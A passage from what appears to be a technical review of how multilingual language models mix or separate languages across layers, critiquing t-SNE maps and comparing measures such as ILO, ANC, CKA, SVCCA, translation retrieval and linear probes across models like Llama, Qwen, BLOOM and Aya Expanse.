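The inference from overlap holds only if a good share of the sentences next to each other on the layer 16 map are also neighbours in the full space. Researchers can check this by counting, for each language, how many neighbours on the map are also neighbours in the full space, and how many of those come from other languages. Wilie and colleagues recognise that such a test is needed, and they base their ILO score on counts of this kind. However, they report the score for Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 but not for Aya Expanse, so it does not confirm the overlaps they name.

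Even genuine mixing of languages in a layer would not show that the layer no longer encodes which language a text is in. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the six models with overlap in the middle layers, simple classifiers identify the language with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. Martins and Dunn measure distances to language centroids and likewise find a consistent level of language-specific organisation in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B.

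### From stability to the structure of the model

The second inference is that the patterns are "inherent to the model's learned structure", because they appear at every perplexity. The test does show that the overlap at layer 16 is not specific to one perplexity setting, but it cannot rule out artefacts common to all the settings.

Some of these come from t-SNE itself. For example, Bergam and colleagues demonstrated that t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, and no choice of perplexity reveals this. The test is also weak wherever the languages are well separated, as they seem to be at layers 0 and 32.

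Other artefacts could already be present in the sentence vectors. All the Aya maps of a layer start from the same vectors, so they share the effects of token count and translation from English. If Aya Expanse has the very large values found in several Llama and Qwen models, those values could also bring sentences together in the middle layers regardless of meaning.

Supporting the stronger claim would require varying the vectors as well as the perplexity, for example by redrawing the same maps from standardised vectors or from averages that leave out the first token. Another useful control would be to use the Chinese versions of half the sentences and the French versions of the other half, so that the map contained no translation pairs. If Chinese and French still overlapped at layer 16, the shared meaning of individual sentences could not be the reason.

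### Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5

In their other maps, Wilie and colleagues cover Qwen-2.5 7B, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B. For Llama and Gemma, they map both the base model and a version trained further to follow instructions. They describe all of these maps in the same terms as Aya Expanse's, with minimal overlap in the early and late layers and overlap across families and regions in the middle.

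This makes it unlikely that the pattern is specific to Aya Expanse. However, the six sets of maps are not fully independent evidence, because the instruction-tuned versions start from the base models and all six sets use the same 31 languages and the same method. Any distortion from that method would probably affect every model. The test with several perplexities covers only Aya Expanse.

Wilie and colleagues also compare models, and find more overlap and "closer clustering of language centers" in Gemma-2 9B than in Aya Expanse. The greater overlap can count as weak evidence if the same languages overlap in one model and are separate in the other. The closer clustering is not evidence, because the distance between two centres on a t-SNE map has no fixed relation to their distance in the model. Gemma-2 may well align languages more closely, but the support for that comes from the researchers'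 neuron correlations rather than from these distances.

A similar problem affects their maps of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 after further training on English mathematics problems. They report fewer overlapping centres and "loosened language clusters" in the middle layers, but the clusters remain tight if the first 12 layers are kept fixed during training. Because t-SNE does not preserve the size of clusters, looser clusters on the map are no evidence of looser clusters in the model. The loss of overlap is more informative, since it suggests that languages that once shared neighbours no longer do.

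### Every layer of Qwen2-7B-Instruct

Plots of only three layers don't show whether languages mix gradually or all at once. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (Shao, Wang and Fang, 2026) plots all 28 layers of Qwen2-7B-Instruct and all 32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. The plots cover four collections of reasoning problems, which GPT-4 translated from English into Chinese, French, Spanish and Hindi.

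Each point on the researchers' t-SNE maps is the vector of the last token in a problem, rather than a sentence average. The model predicts the first word of its answer from this vector. The researchers also moved the answer options in front of the question to make the patterns in their similarity measurements more pronounced. They don't report the perplexity used for the t-SNE maps.

The points cluster by language in the layers near the input and the output, and become increasingly mixed in the layers between. The series begins at layer 1, after the first block, so it leaves out the token vectors at layer 0. Even so, some of the early separation may come from the different full stops used in Chinese and Hindi.

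The three methods support different parts of the conclusion. PCA projects the vectors without stretching them, so two points on an unscaled PCA plot are never farther apart than they are in the full space. Languages that appear separate on such a plot are therefore also separate in the full space, and language must be among the largest differences between the vectors. Overlap on a PCA plot is much weaker evidence that the languages are mixed. t-SNE and UMAP add some evidence that vectors from different languages are near neighbours. Since both methods work from nearest neighbours, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods.

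The plots alone support the conclusion that language is a major difference among the last-token vectors in the early and late layers and a less prominent one in the middle layers. They do not show that the middle layers represent the same problem similarly in all five languages. For example, every logic puzzle in the ProofWriter collection requires judging whether a statement is true, false or unknown, so vectors from different languages could mix because the puzzles require the same kind of answer.

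Measurements in the full space make it less likely that a shared task or a few very large values explain everything. Shao and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between translations of the same problem, and between different problems in the same language. Similarity between translations rises towards the middle layers and falls at the end, while similarity between different problems falls and then rises. A shared task or a few very large values should have made different problems more similar in the middle too.

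The measurements also show where a picture can mislead about timing. For the English and Chinese versions of ProofWriter in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average similarity develops like this:

| Layer | 1 | 4 | 13 | 24 | 28 | 30 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between translations | 0.582 | 0.772 | 0.851 | 0.813 | 0.677 | 0.629 | 0.357 |

Most of the rise happens in the first four layers, and the decline is well under way by layer 28. A series of t-SNE maps could show the languages separating earlier or later than this, because islands appear once most of a point's neighbours are in its own language, even if they are only slightly more similar to it than points in other languages are.

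Shao and colleagues divide the models into three stages based on similarity measurements rather than the plots. They placed the first boundary where the rise in similarity between translations stops accelerating, and used the similarity between adjacent layers to place the later ones. In Llama-3, the final stage covers only the last two layers. By then the similarity in the table has fallen from 0.813 to 0.629, so the languages begin to separate before this stage starts.

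### BLOOM and LLaMA

Llama models learn mostly from English, so comparing one with a model trained on a broader mix of languages could show whether the pattern depends on English. *Analyzing Multilingual Representations in Large Language Models* (Zuo, 2024) compares the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2 with a BLOOM model of about the same size, which was trained on 46 natural languages. It uses 1,012 FLORES sentences in each of 15 languages and averages each sentence's token vectors at eight depths, from layer 0 to the last layer.

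The t-SNE maps show only Llama-2. Zuo describes the points as densely clustered and overlapping in the middle layers and more dispersed in the lower and higher layers. Only the overlap can count as evidence, for the same reason as with the loosened clusters above.

At layer 16, English, French, German, Catalan, Occitan, Russian and Bulgarian overlap. Luxembourgish, Limburgish, Belarusian, Bashkir, Sindhi, Arabic and Persian have little or no overlap with other languages, and Chinese is on its own. High-resource languages are therefore both inside and outside the overlapping group, which also includes low-resource Occitan. The map shows these groups for only one layer of Llama-2 and supports no conclusion about BLOOM.

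To compare the models, Zuo used singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). For each of two languages, SVCCA keeps the 780 directions in which its sentence vectors vary most. It then finds the weighted combinations of the first language's directions that correlate most strongly with combinations of the second's. The score is the average of these correlations.

By this measure, Chinese is fairly similar to the other high-resource languages, with scores of 86.2 to 86.8%, although it is isolated on the map. These results are compatible, although Zuo treats them as inconsistent, because SVCCA can shift, rotate and stretch each language's vectors to find a match. If all the Chinese vectors were in a distant region but had the same internal arrangement as the English ones, SVCCA would give a perfect score and t-SNE would show a separate cluster.

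The scores themselves need care, because two sets of random numbers already reach 82.0%. Each of the 780 directions is a list of 1,012 values, one per sentence, so both languages' directions lie in a space of 1,012 dimensions. Two subspaces with 780 dimensions each must share at least

$$780 + 780 - 1012 = 548$$

of them, and every shared dimension has a correlation of 1. The score can therefore never fall below 548/780, or about 70%, even if the languages have nothing in common. In Llama-2, the average at layer 16 is 87.8% among six high-resource languages and 84.5% among five low-resource ones. The whole difference is a little over three points, not far above the random baseline.

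The average similarity between languages is highest in the middle layers of both models, and starts to drop at layer 16 in BLOOM and layer 24 in Llama-2. Arabic's similarity scores with languages such as English and French are higher in BLOOM than in Llama-2, while those for German, Russian and Bulgarian are lower. BLOOM's training data includes Arabic but not the other three, while Llama-2's includes those three but not Arabic. The models also tokenize text differently, and the same Arabic sentences take 107,276 tokens in Llama-2 and 31,481 in BLOOM. It is unclear from the scores which of these two differences matters more.

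*LinguaMap*, a more recent paper, measures the cosine similarity between BLOOM's and Qwen's hidden states for English exam questions and for the same questions in Spanish, French, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi. In both models, the similarity between English and the other languages rises sharply in the early layers, stays stable in the middle and declines in the last ones. This makes it more likely that the middle layers bring languages together even when English does not dominate the training data, although the paper does not supply the missing t-SNE map of BLOOM.

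### multilingual-e5-large before and after editing

Vectors from different layers differ in many ways at once. *LANGSAE EDITING* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) instead compares vectors from one model before and after an attempt to remove language identity. The model, multilingual-e5-large, turns a text into a single vector of 1,024 numbers for use in search. When a collection contains several languages, the search tends to favour texts in the language of the query.

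The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a small number of units from a large set and then reconstructs the vector from them. Theirs has 262,144 units, of which at most 4,096 are active for any text. For each language, they listed the units that were active in at least 99.9% of its texts. To edit a vector, they set the units listed for its language to zero and reconstructed the vector from the remaining units.

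Kim and colleagues drew three t-SNE maps with 1,000 texts per language. On the first, the original vectors form separate regions with little overlap. The second uses only the language-related units, and the separation is often sharper. The third shows the edited vectors, and the languages are much more interleaved. They ran t-SNE separately for each map and caution readers to look only at separation, overlap and local neighbourhoods.

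The second map is weaker evidence than it looks because language labels helped to choose the units behind it. For the other maps in this section, neither t-SNE nor the steps before it used language labels. Some of the chosen units are active for almost every text in one language and less reliably in the others, so vectors made from them should separate by language. The map confirms that the selection worked, but it cannot show how much of the original separation these units caused.

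The third map is more useful because its contrast with the first supports the conclusion that the editing made neighbourhoods less dominated by a single language. Reconstruction alone could in principle have blurred the languages, and no map shows vectors that were reconstructed without removing any units. But the reconstructed vectors retain about 99.8% of the variance, and reconstruction alone barely changed the search results.

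Kim and colleagues also counted languages in the full space. They ran 900 Chinese queries on a collection with equal numbers of texts in ten languages, took the 20 closest texts for each query and discarded the correct answers. Chinese texts made up 97.7% of the remaining texts before editing and 40.4% afterwards. The drop confirms the change on the maps, but Chinese texts were still heavily over-represented, since they make up only 10% of the collection. A map with well-mixed colours can easily hide a preference of this size.

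Mixed colours also do not show that the vectors still represent meaning. When the researchers lowered the threshold for removing units from 99.9% to 99.5%, the average score for search quality fell from 0.65 to 0.09, on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not plot these damaged vectors, but the plot might look even more mixed than the one for the successful edit, because vectors that have lost most of their content have few differences left that t-SNE could use to separate languages.

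## Measuring in the full space how far languages mix

A count of search results showed a preference for Chinese texts that was not visible in the map of the edited multilingual-e5-large vectors. The same kind of count works for any model's hidden states. It uses the nearest neighbours in the original space, so t-SNE's distortions cannot affect it.

The simplest summary is the average share of a sentence's neighbours that come from other languages. With 31 equally sampled languages, this share is 0 if the languages are fully separate and 30/31, or about 97%, if they mix at random. At 50%, a sentence's own language is still about 15 times as common among its neighbours as it would be under random mixing.

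### Interlingual Local Overlap

Wilie and colleagues proposed Interlingual Local Overlap (ILO), a score that counts how many different languages surround a sentence. It has two parts, each describing one language at one layer.

The bridge score, $B$, is the share of the language's sentences whose $k$ nearest neighbours include at least $\tau$ different other languages. The main results use $k = 10$, $\tau = 5$ and Euclidean distance. Reachability, $R$, is the fraction of the other languages that turn up at least once among the neighbours of any of the language's sentences. ILO is the harmonic mean of the two:

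$$\text{ILO} = \frac{2BR}{B + R}$$

Suppose that 598 of the 997 Danish sentences have five or more other languages among their ten neighbours, and that all 30 other languages appear somewhere in those neighbourhoods. Then $B$ is 0.6, $R$ is 1, and their harmonic mean, ILO, is $1.2/1.6 = 0.75$. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower value than an ordinary average is, and it is 0 if either value is 0. The layer's score is the average ILO over all languages.

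ILO can rank sentences differently from the simple share of foreign neighbours. A Danish sentence meets the threshold if it has five Danish neighbours and one each from Swedish, German, Dutch, English and French. It does not meet the threshold if it has two Danish, four Swedish and four German neighbours, although eight of the ten are then foreign. A low ILO can therefore mean that languages mix only within small groups of related languages, and the simple share helps to distinguish this from real separation.

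### What a high ILO leaves open

Reachability adds little information to the ILO score. The 997 sentences of a language have 9,970 neighbours in total, and 30 of these, one from each other language, are enough for a perfect reachability of 1. If only 1% of the neighbours came from other languages, spread evenly at random, reachability would already average about 0.97. When reachability is 1, ILO equals $2B/(1+B)$, which is just the bridge score rescaled to look higher, so a bridge score of 0.2 becomes an ILO of 0.33. Papers should report the bridge score as well.

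The threshold of five languages is also lenient. Under random mixing, the expected number of other languages among ten neighbours is

$$30\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{30}{31}\right)^{10}\right) \approx 8.4$$

and fewer than one sentence in 3,000 would fall short of five. But ILO can reach 1 long before the languages mix this well, since it is enough for every sentence to have five neighbours in its own language and five in others.

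Wilie and colleagues tried two other pairs of settings on Llama-3.1 and found the same trends across layers, although the scores themselves moved:

| $k$ and $\tau$ | Other languages expected under random mixing | Average ILO compared with the main setting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 3 | 4.5 | 0.03 to 0.05 higher |
| 10 and 5 | 8.4 | – |
| 20 and 10 | 14.4 | 0.10 to 0.15 lower |

Part of the drop in the last row occurs simply because languages repeat more often among twenty neighbours than among ten. Scores computed with different settings or different numbers of languages are not comparable.

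ILO's most important gap is that it uses only the languages of a sentence's neighbours, not their meaning. If a layer kept only a rough measure of sentence length, on the same scale in every language, the languages would mix almost at random and ILO would be close to 1, although the layer would hold no shared meaning. A stricter threshold of $\tau = 10$ would help a little. If all ten nearest neighbours are translations, they come from ten different languages, whereas random mixing produces ten different languages for only about 13% of sentences. The score could therefore separate the two cases, but only indirectly.

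Layers with high ILO also show overlap on Wilie and colleagues' t-SNE maps, which they take as validation of the score. This is weaker support than it seems, because both methods start from the nearest neighbours of the same vectors. The agreement mainly suggests that t-SNE preserved those neighbourhoods reasonably well.

### Translation retrieval

Translation retrieval directly tests whether vectors match across languages by meaning. For each English sentence, one finds the nearest French vector, and accuracy is the share of sentences for which that vector belongs to the correct translation. With 997 candidates, random guessing is right about 0.1% of the time. Retrieval does not measure mixing, as the XLM-R results showed earlier, because the search covers only the target language.

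A few vectors may be close to almost everything and attract many wrong matches. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2026) includes corrections for this. One of the corrections divides the cosine similarity of a pair by the average similarity of both sentences to their nearest neighbours in their own languages. Suppose an English sentence scores 0.80 with its translation and 0.82 with a wrong candidate that is close to everything. If the averages for the two pairs are 0.65 and 0.75, the corrected scores are 1.23 and 1.09, so the translation now scores higher. In one of the paper's comparisons for Qwen3-14B, corrected and uncorrected retrieval gave almost identical correlations.

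Retrieval may still succeed because of something simpler than the meaning of the whole sentence, such as a name or a date that no other candidate contains. Al Ali and colleagues also use a harder test by Ravisankar and colleagues, in which every candidate combines the same passage with a different answer. Because all the candidates share a topic, the vector has to reflect which answer is correct.

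To test whether translations are closer to each other than to all other sentences, including those in the same language, one can find each sentence's 30 nearest neighbours across all 31 languages and compute the share that are its translations. Neither ILO nor ordinary retrieval shows this. The share is 100% when translations are fully aligned and 0.1% when sentences are mixed at random. Reporting it alongside the share of neighbours in other languages helps distinguish mixing by meaning from mixing for other reasons.

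The clearest layer-by-layer retrieval figures come from two older models, multilingual BERT and XLM-R, in which accuracy peaked at layer 8 of 12. Al Ali and colleagues computed retrieval and other alignment scores for three newer models, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and Ministral-3-14B, on 997 FLORES sentences in 44 languages. They wanted to know how well each score predicts performance, so they kept only the layer with the highest score. Their correlations therefore do not show where in the model the representations of translations converge.

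In Qwen3-14B, they compared each language's alignment with English to its average alignment with all the other languages. If the two are strongly correlated, a study can test only against English and skip most of the comparisons. For retrieval, the correlation was 0.95 with a position-weighted mean, which gives later tokens more weight, but only 0.55 with a plain mean. A possible reason is the very large values that many models produce at the first token. In a sentence of 25 tokens, the first token makes up 4% of a plain mean and 0.3% of a position-weighted one.

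### Average Neuron-wise Correlation

Del and Fishel introduced Average Neuron-wise Correlation (ANC) in *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited*. A neuron here is one of the $d$ dimensions of the sentence vector. For each neuron, one lists its values over all the English sentences and over their French translations, in the same order, and computes the correlation between the two lists. ANC is the average over all neurons:

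$$\text{ANC} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \left|\text{corr}(x_i, y_i)\right|$$

Suppose a neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2 for three English sentences and 10, 11 and 12 for their French translations. The correlation is 1, although the two languages are far apart on this neuron. ANC therefore measures whether the neurons respond to content in the same way, and a constant offset between languages doesn't affect it. If the French values were 12, 11 and 10, the correlation would be −1, which Del and Fishel also count as 1. They take the absolute value because the next layer can reverse a sign with a single negative weight. Wilie and colleagues omit the absolute value from their printed formula, so the two versions may give somewhat different scores.

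ANC gives every neuron the same weight, so it isn't dominated by the few dimensions with enormous values that can dominate a distance. Like ILO, however, it can be high even when a layer doesn't capture meaning. It would be high in the imaginary layer that holds only sentence length, because long sentences have long translations.

Wilie and colleagues computed ANC at every layer of six models for all pairs of their 31 languages. Similarity rises from the early layers and falls towards the output, as in the three-stage picture, but how similar two languages are depends on the pair. In Aya Expanse, pairs of high-resource languages score highest, and pairs that include a low-resource language score lower. Languages of the same family correlate better on average than languages of different families, and the same is true of regions. As with the maps, these groups overlap too much to tell which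 property is responsible.

The highest-scoring pairs are mostly unsurprising. Russian and Ukrainian, Chinese and Yue Chinese, and English and French are among the ten best in all six models. Yue Chinese is the only low-resource language in any model's top ten. Aya Expanse differs from the other models in also having English–Indonesian and French–Indonesian in its top ten. This makes the overlap between English and Indonesian on its t-SNE map of layer 16 more credible. The map also shows Chinese overlapping with French, but that pair is not in the top ten.

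ANC also differs between Gemma-2 9B and Aya Expanse 8B. In the middle layers of Gemma-2, the average correlations are consistently above 0.5. In Aya Expanse, only the averages for pairs of high-resource languages and pairs from the same region exceed 0.5. Gemma-2's neurons respond more similarly across a wider range of languages, but its languages may not lie closer together, since ANC can be just as high when they are far apart.

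An ANC of 0.5 has no special meaning. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) compared measures on 21 base models and ten languages. Averaged over all layers and language pairs, ANC is 0.66 for Qwen3-8B and 0.35 for OPT-6.7B, a model trained mainly on English. Shared names, numbers and sentence lengths may account for some of OPT-6.7B's score. A useful baseline for ANC is therefore a model with little multilingual training, or the same model with the sentences shuffled so that the pairs are no longer translations.

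### CKA and SVCCA

Two older measures compare the internal arrangement of two languages but ignore where each language lies in the space. Researchers developed them to compare different networks, whose neurons do not correspond to each other.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) effectively builds a table for each language that shows how similar every sentence is to every other sentence, and then compares the two tables. If $X$ and $Y$ hold the English and French sentence vectors as rows, with each column centred on zero, linear CKA is

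$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1. Shifting one language, rotating it or multiplying all its vectors by a constant leaves CKA unchanged. Two languages can have a CKA of 1 and share no neighbours at all.

SVCCA, which Zuo used to compare BLOOM and Llama-2, can also stretch some directions more than others to find a match, so it detects shared information even when the model arranges it quite differently in the two languages. Kudugunta and colleagues used it on a translation model for 103 languages and found that a language's place in the model depended on the task as well as on the text. When the model translated into English, the source languages became more similar towards the top of the encoder, the part that processes the source sentence.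 When it translated out of English, the vectors for the same English sentences diverged depending on the target language.

CKA also gives more weight to directions with large variance, so it can miss similarity that other measures detect. Del and Fishel trained a small version of XLM-R on four languages, with extra normalisation steps in each block. CKA between English and the other languages dropped to nearly zero in layers 6 to 12, and a second training run gave the same result. Yet in those layers, retrieval found the right French translation among 10,000 candidates more than half the time. SVCCA gave values of about 0.5 to 0.8, and ANC was also well above zero.

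CKA does not always fail like this. *How Do Multilingual Encoders Learn Cross-lingual Representation?* (2022) compares small masked language models and reports correlations above 0.9 between CKA and sentence-level alignment in four language pairs. It attributes the agreement to CKA being unaffected by rotations. In the larger comparison by Holmström and colleagues, however, CKA hardly distinguished the models. It was 0.58 for the mainly English OPT-6.7B and 0.63 for Qwen3-8B, which was trained on 119 languages and dialects. They attribute this to a direction that all the vectors share. But centring already removes a constant shift, so a few dimensions with very large variance seem a likelier cause.

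### How much newer open models mix

Holmström and colleagues also computed ILO, using tokens in place of sentences. They took 10,000 tokens per language from FLORES and set $k = 5$ and $\tau = 3$ with cosine similarity. The highest value at any layer varies widely:

| Models | Training languages | Peak ILO |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 125M to 6.7B | Mainly English | 0.09 to 0.15, rising with size |
| BLOOM, 560M to 7.1B | 46 | 0.25 to 0.40, rising with size |
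| XGLM, 564M to 7.5B | 30 in most versions | 0.26 in the smallest, 0.44 at 4.5B, 0.24 at 7.5B |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 119 | 0.35 to 0.66, rising with size |
| SmolLM3, 3B | Mainly six, with some text in three more | 0.70 |

Random mixing of ten languages would give about 0.96 under these settings. If reachability is 1, SmolLM3's 0.70 corresponds to a bridge score of about 0.54, which means that a little over half of its tokens have three or more other languages among their five nearest neighbours. Even the most mixed layer of the most mixed model in this group is far from a space where language has no effect on which tokens are close together.

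The number of training languages does not explain the order, since SmolLM3 comes first with the fewest languages of the multilingual models. The amount of training data might, since SmolLM3 and Qwen3 were trained on trillions of tokens and BLOOM on only 350 billion, but the families also differ in many other ways. Because the ten test languages are all fairly well represented in training data, we can infer little from the table about languages like Sundanese or Sinhala.

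The models rank similarly whether ILO is computed from tokens or sentences, but their scores differ. In many models, any two vectors point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. When Holmström and colleagues subtracted the overall mean to remove this shared direction, token-level ILO changed by at most 0.01, while sentence-level ILO changed by up to 0.127, with the largest changes in Qwen3-14B and SmolLM3. This check matters only for scores that use cosine similarity.

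The same study shows how reducing the vectors before measuring them can mislead. One of its measures keeps only the principal components that hold 98% of the variance, treats each language as a cloud of points in that space, and counts the tokens that fit another language's cloud better than their own. In Qwen3-8B, 90% of tokens did so at the peak layer. This figure is an unreliable sign of mixing because the measure kept only two of the 4,096 dimensions, and most of the information about language lay in the others. Two dimensions were enough to reach 98% probably because of very large values. The measure gave 3% for both XGLM-4.5B and OPT-6.7B, although XGLM's ILO of 0.44 was three times OPT's.

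### Which score predicts performance

If a measure captures something the model uses, it should predict how well skills carry over between languages. Holmström and colleagues fine-tuned each model on English examples of five tasks and tested it in up to nine other languages. They then compared the results with each measure, both across models and across languages within one model:

| Measure | Rank correlation across 21 models | Across 16 models, without OPT | Median across languages within a model |
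|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| ANC | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| CKA | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.47 |

The last column uses similarity to English for ANC and CKA. ILO is the best of these measures for comparing models, and the only one whose correlation remained significant when the researchers compared models only within the same family. Wilie and colleagues had claimed less for the score, writing that it does not predict transfer. Some caution is still warranted, because the 7.5B version of XGLM has little more than half the peak ILO of the 4.5B version but a better average result on the five tasks, at 0.60 against 0.55.

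Al Ali and colleagues recommend ANC instead, with a position-weighted mean. The two recommendations are consistent, because they compared languages within a model, and ANC also does better than ILO on that comparison in the table. For reading comprehension, their best score correlated with accuracy at 0.92 in the base version of Qwen3-14B, 0.70 in Gemma-3-12B and 0.97 in Ministral-3-14B. These figures are somewhat optimistic, since each is the highest of 27 variants. A few languages in which a model is very weak, such as Amharic in Ministral-3, can also raise the correlation considerably.

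*From Neurons to Semantics* (2025) proposes another measure, NeuronXA, and reports that it predicts performance better than CKA, SVCCA and ANC. Good prediction does not prove that languages mix. Well-trained models may also both mix languages and perform well without one causing the other.

### Choosing a measure, and the most mixed layer

| Question | Measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
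| Do neighbours come from other languages? | Share of foreign neighbours | Whether they are translations |
| Do many different languages meet in one place? | ILO, with the bridge score | Whether they are translations |
| Can one find a sentence's translation in a given language? | Translation retrieval | Neighbours in the sentence's own language |
| Are translations closer than all other sentences? | Share of translations among the 30 nearest neighbours | By how much they are closer |
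| Do the same neurons respond to the same content? | ANC | The distance between the languages |
| Do two languages have the same internal arrangement? | CKA | Their positions, and much of what happens in dimensions with little variance |
| Do two languages carry the same information in any linear form? | SVCCA, with a random baseline | Positions, angles and scale |

Since the measures capture different properties, they can also disagree about which layer is the most mixed. Holmström and colleagues list the layer at which each one peaks:

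| Model (number of its last layer) | ILO | ANC | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7.1B (29) | 17 | 21 | 17 |
| XGLM-7.5B (31) | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3-4B (35) | 11 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3-8B (35) | 18 | 11 | 34 |
| Qwen3-14B (39) | 24 | 14 | 20 |
| SmolLM3-3B (35) | 10 | 10 | 34 |

CKA's peak is the least trustworthy. In three of these models it falls on the second-to-last layer, where most other evidence shows languages separating again. In the smallest OPT and XGLM models it falls on layer 0.

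The ILO and ANC peaks agree in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3 but are ten layers apart in Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B's neurons may first come to respond alike in different languages, with the offsets between the languages shrinking only later, but BLOOM shows the reverse order. The two measures are also not quite comparable, because ILO used single tokens and ANC used sentence means. The peak layer can also be almost arbitrary if the curve is flat around it, so the whole curve is more informative than the peak layer alone.

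These peaks also matter when choosing which layer to map. Maps of a model's middle usually show the halfway layer, which is about layer 18 in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3. By both ILO and ANC, the languages in these two models are most alike seven or eight layers earlier.

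## Finding the language information that remains in the middle layers

The languages in Qwen3-8B mix most at layer 18, about halfway through the model, as measured by ILO. Punglia and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 21 on mathematics problems translated into eleven languages. The probe identified the language of new problems with 100% accuracy. The two results are compatible because languages can mix while a small, consistent difference still identifies them.

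### A small offset in a large space

Suppose that the English and French versions of a sentence have identical vectors except on one axis, where every English vector has the value 0 and every French vector has the value 1. Within each language, sentences with different meanings are about 10 apart. An English sentence's nearest neighbour is then always its French translation, which is 1 away. But a straight boundary at 0.5 on that axis still separates all the English sentences from all the French ones.

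If the offset grows to 12, an English sentence is farther from its translation than from the other English sentences, and every sentence's nearest neighbour is in its own language. The boundary moves to 6 and still separates the languages without error.

| Offset | Distance to the translation | To an unrelated sentence in the same language | To an unrelated sentence in the other language | Nearest neighbour | Probe accuracy |
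|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10.05 | The translation | 100% |
| 12 | 12 | 10 | 15.6 | Same language | 100% |

The nearest neighbours change when the offset passes 10, but the probe's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish a layer where translations are nearest neighbours from one where the languages are far apart.

The example assumes that a sentence's meaning does not affect its position along the language axis. In a real model it would, but the effect can be small when there are many dimensions. If sentences vary equally in all directions of a 4,096-dimensional space and are about 10 apart, their standard deviation along any one axis is only 0.11. The boundary at 0.5 is then 4.5 standard deviations from each language's mean, so about three sentences in a million fall on the wrong side. In a plane, sentences the same distance apart would have a standard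 deviation of 5 along each axis, and 46% would fall on the wrong side.

In 2022, Chang and colleagues found a similar arrangement in XLM-R. After subtracting the centroids, they compared the directions in which each language's token vectors vary most, typically 335 of the 768 dimensions. In layers 6 to 11, the average difference between two languages was equivalent to a rotation of less than five degrees.

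They then looked for the axes that best separate the languages. The vectors moved surprisingly little along these axes between layers 5 and 9. Other axes encoded a token's position or part of speech in the same way across languages. The middle layers can therefore change much of a sentence's representation, but the sentence's language can still be read from nearly the same place.

### Neighbours and linear classifiers on the same vectors

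Lopo and colleagues used two kinds of classifier to identify languages from the same vectors. One assigns a sentence the most common language among its nearest neighbours, and the other draws linear boundaries between languages. They compared Qwen2.5-0.5B with LaBSE, a sentence model trained to pull translations together in the last layer. The table shows F1 scores for the 204 languages of FLORES-200. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of a language's sentences that the classifier identifies and the share of its guesses for that language that are correct. A perfect score is 100.

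| Model and classifier | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 55.3 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, linear | 94.2 | 91.8 | 92.5 |
| LaBSE, nearest neighbours | 88.4 | 78.9 | 3.9 |
| LaBSE, linear | 95.1 | 94.2 | 70.9 |

The last layer of LaBSE is a real case of the small offset. A sentence's neighbours give almost no information about its language, yet the linear classifier still scores 70.9. The training and test sentences were different, so a test sentence's own translations were not among its possible neighbours. Its neighbours could therefore identify its language only if unrelated sentences in that language were closer than unrelated sentences in other languages. With an offset of 1 in the example, those distances are almost the same, at 10 and 10.05.

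In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the neighbour score falls by a third from the first layer to the middle layer, to 55.3, while the linear score falls by only about 2.5 points. A neighbour score of 55.3 is still far above chance for 204 languages, so the middle layer of this small model is not close to random mixing. The gap between the methods is wider on NusaX, a collection of 12 languages mostly from Indonesia, where the neighbour classifier scores 25.1 in the middle layer and the linear one scores 87.1.

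### Llama 3.2 1B at every layer

Martins and Dunn examined all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B to test whether language-specific information is confined to the first and last layers. They computed centroids for Portuguese, Spanish and French at each layer from parallel European Parliament sentences, then checked which centroid was closest to each sentence. At every layer, at least 96.5% of the sentences in each language were closest to their own language's centroid. At layer 8, the figures were 99.7% for Portuguese, 98.4% for Spanish and 99.1% for French. On TED talk transcripts, the lowest figure was 92.1%, for French at layer 3, and all three languages were above 96% at layer 8.

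The results support the claim that language identity remains readable in every layer, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that language, rather than content, dominates the arrangement of sentences in every layer. Comparing distances to two centroids amounts to drawing a boundary halfway between them. In the example, the test would therefore give 100% even with an offset of 1, when every sentence's nearest neighbour is its translation. Showing that language outweighs content would require comparing a sentence's distance to its translation with its distances to other sentences in its language.

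They also report average distances to the centroids, but they standardised these separately at each layer, so a uniform shrinking of all distances would not appear. If the languages moved closer together in the middle layers relative to the spread of the sentences, the figures could partly reflect that.

#### Strings that could be Spanish or Portuguese

Some sentences are correct in both Spanish and Portuguese, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). Martins and Dunn collected 70 of these strings from news sources, had native speakers of both languages check them, and compared their vectors with the parliamentary centroids. The percentage of strings closest to each centroid changes erratically from layer to layer:

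| Layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 85 | 99 | 17 | 42 | 77 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
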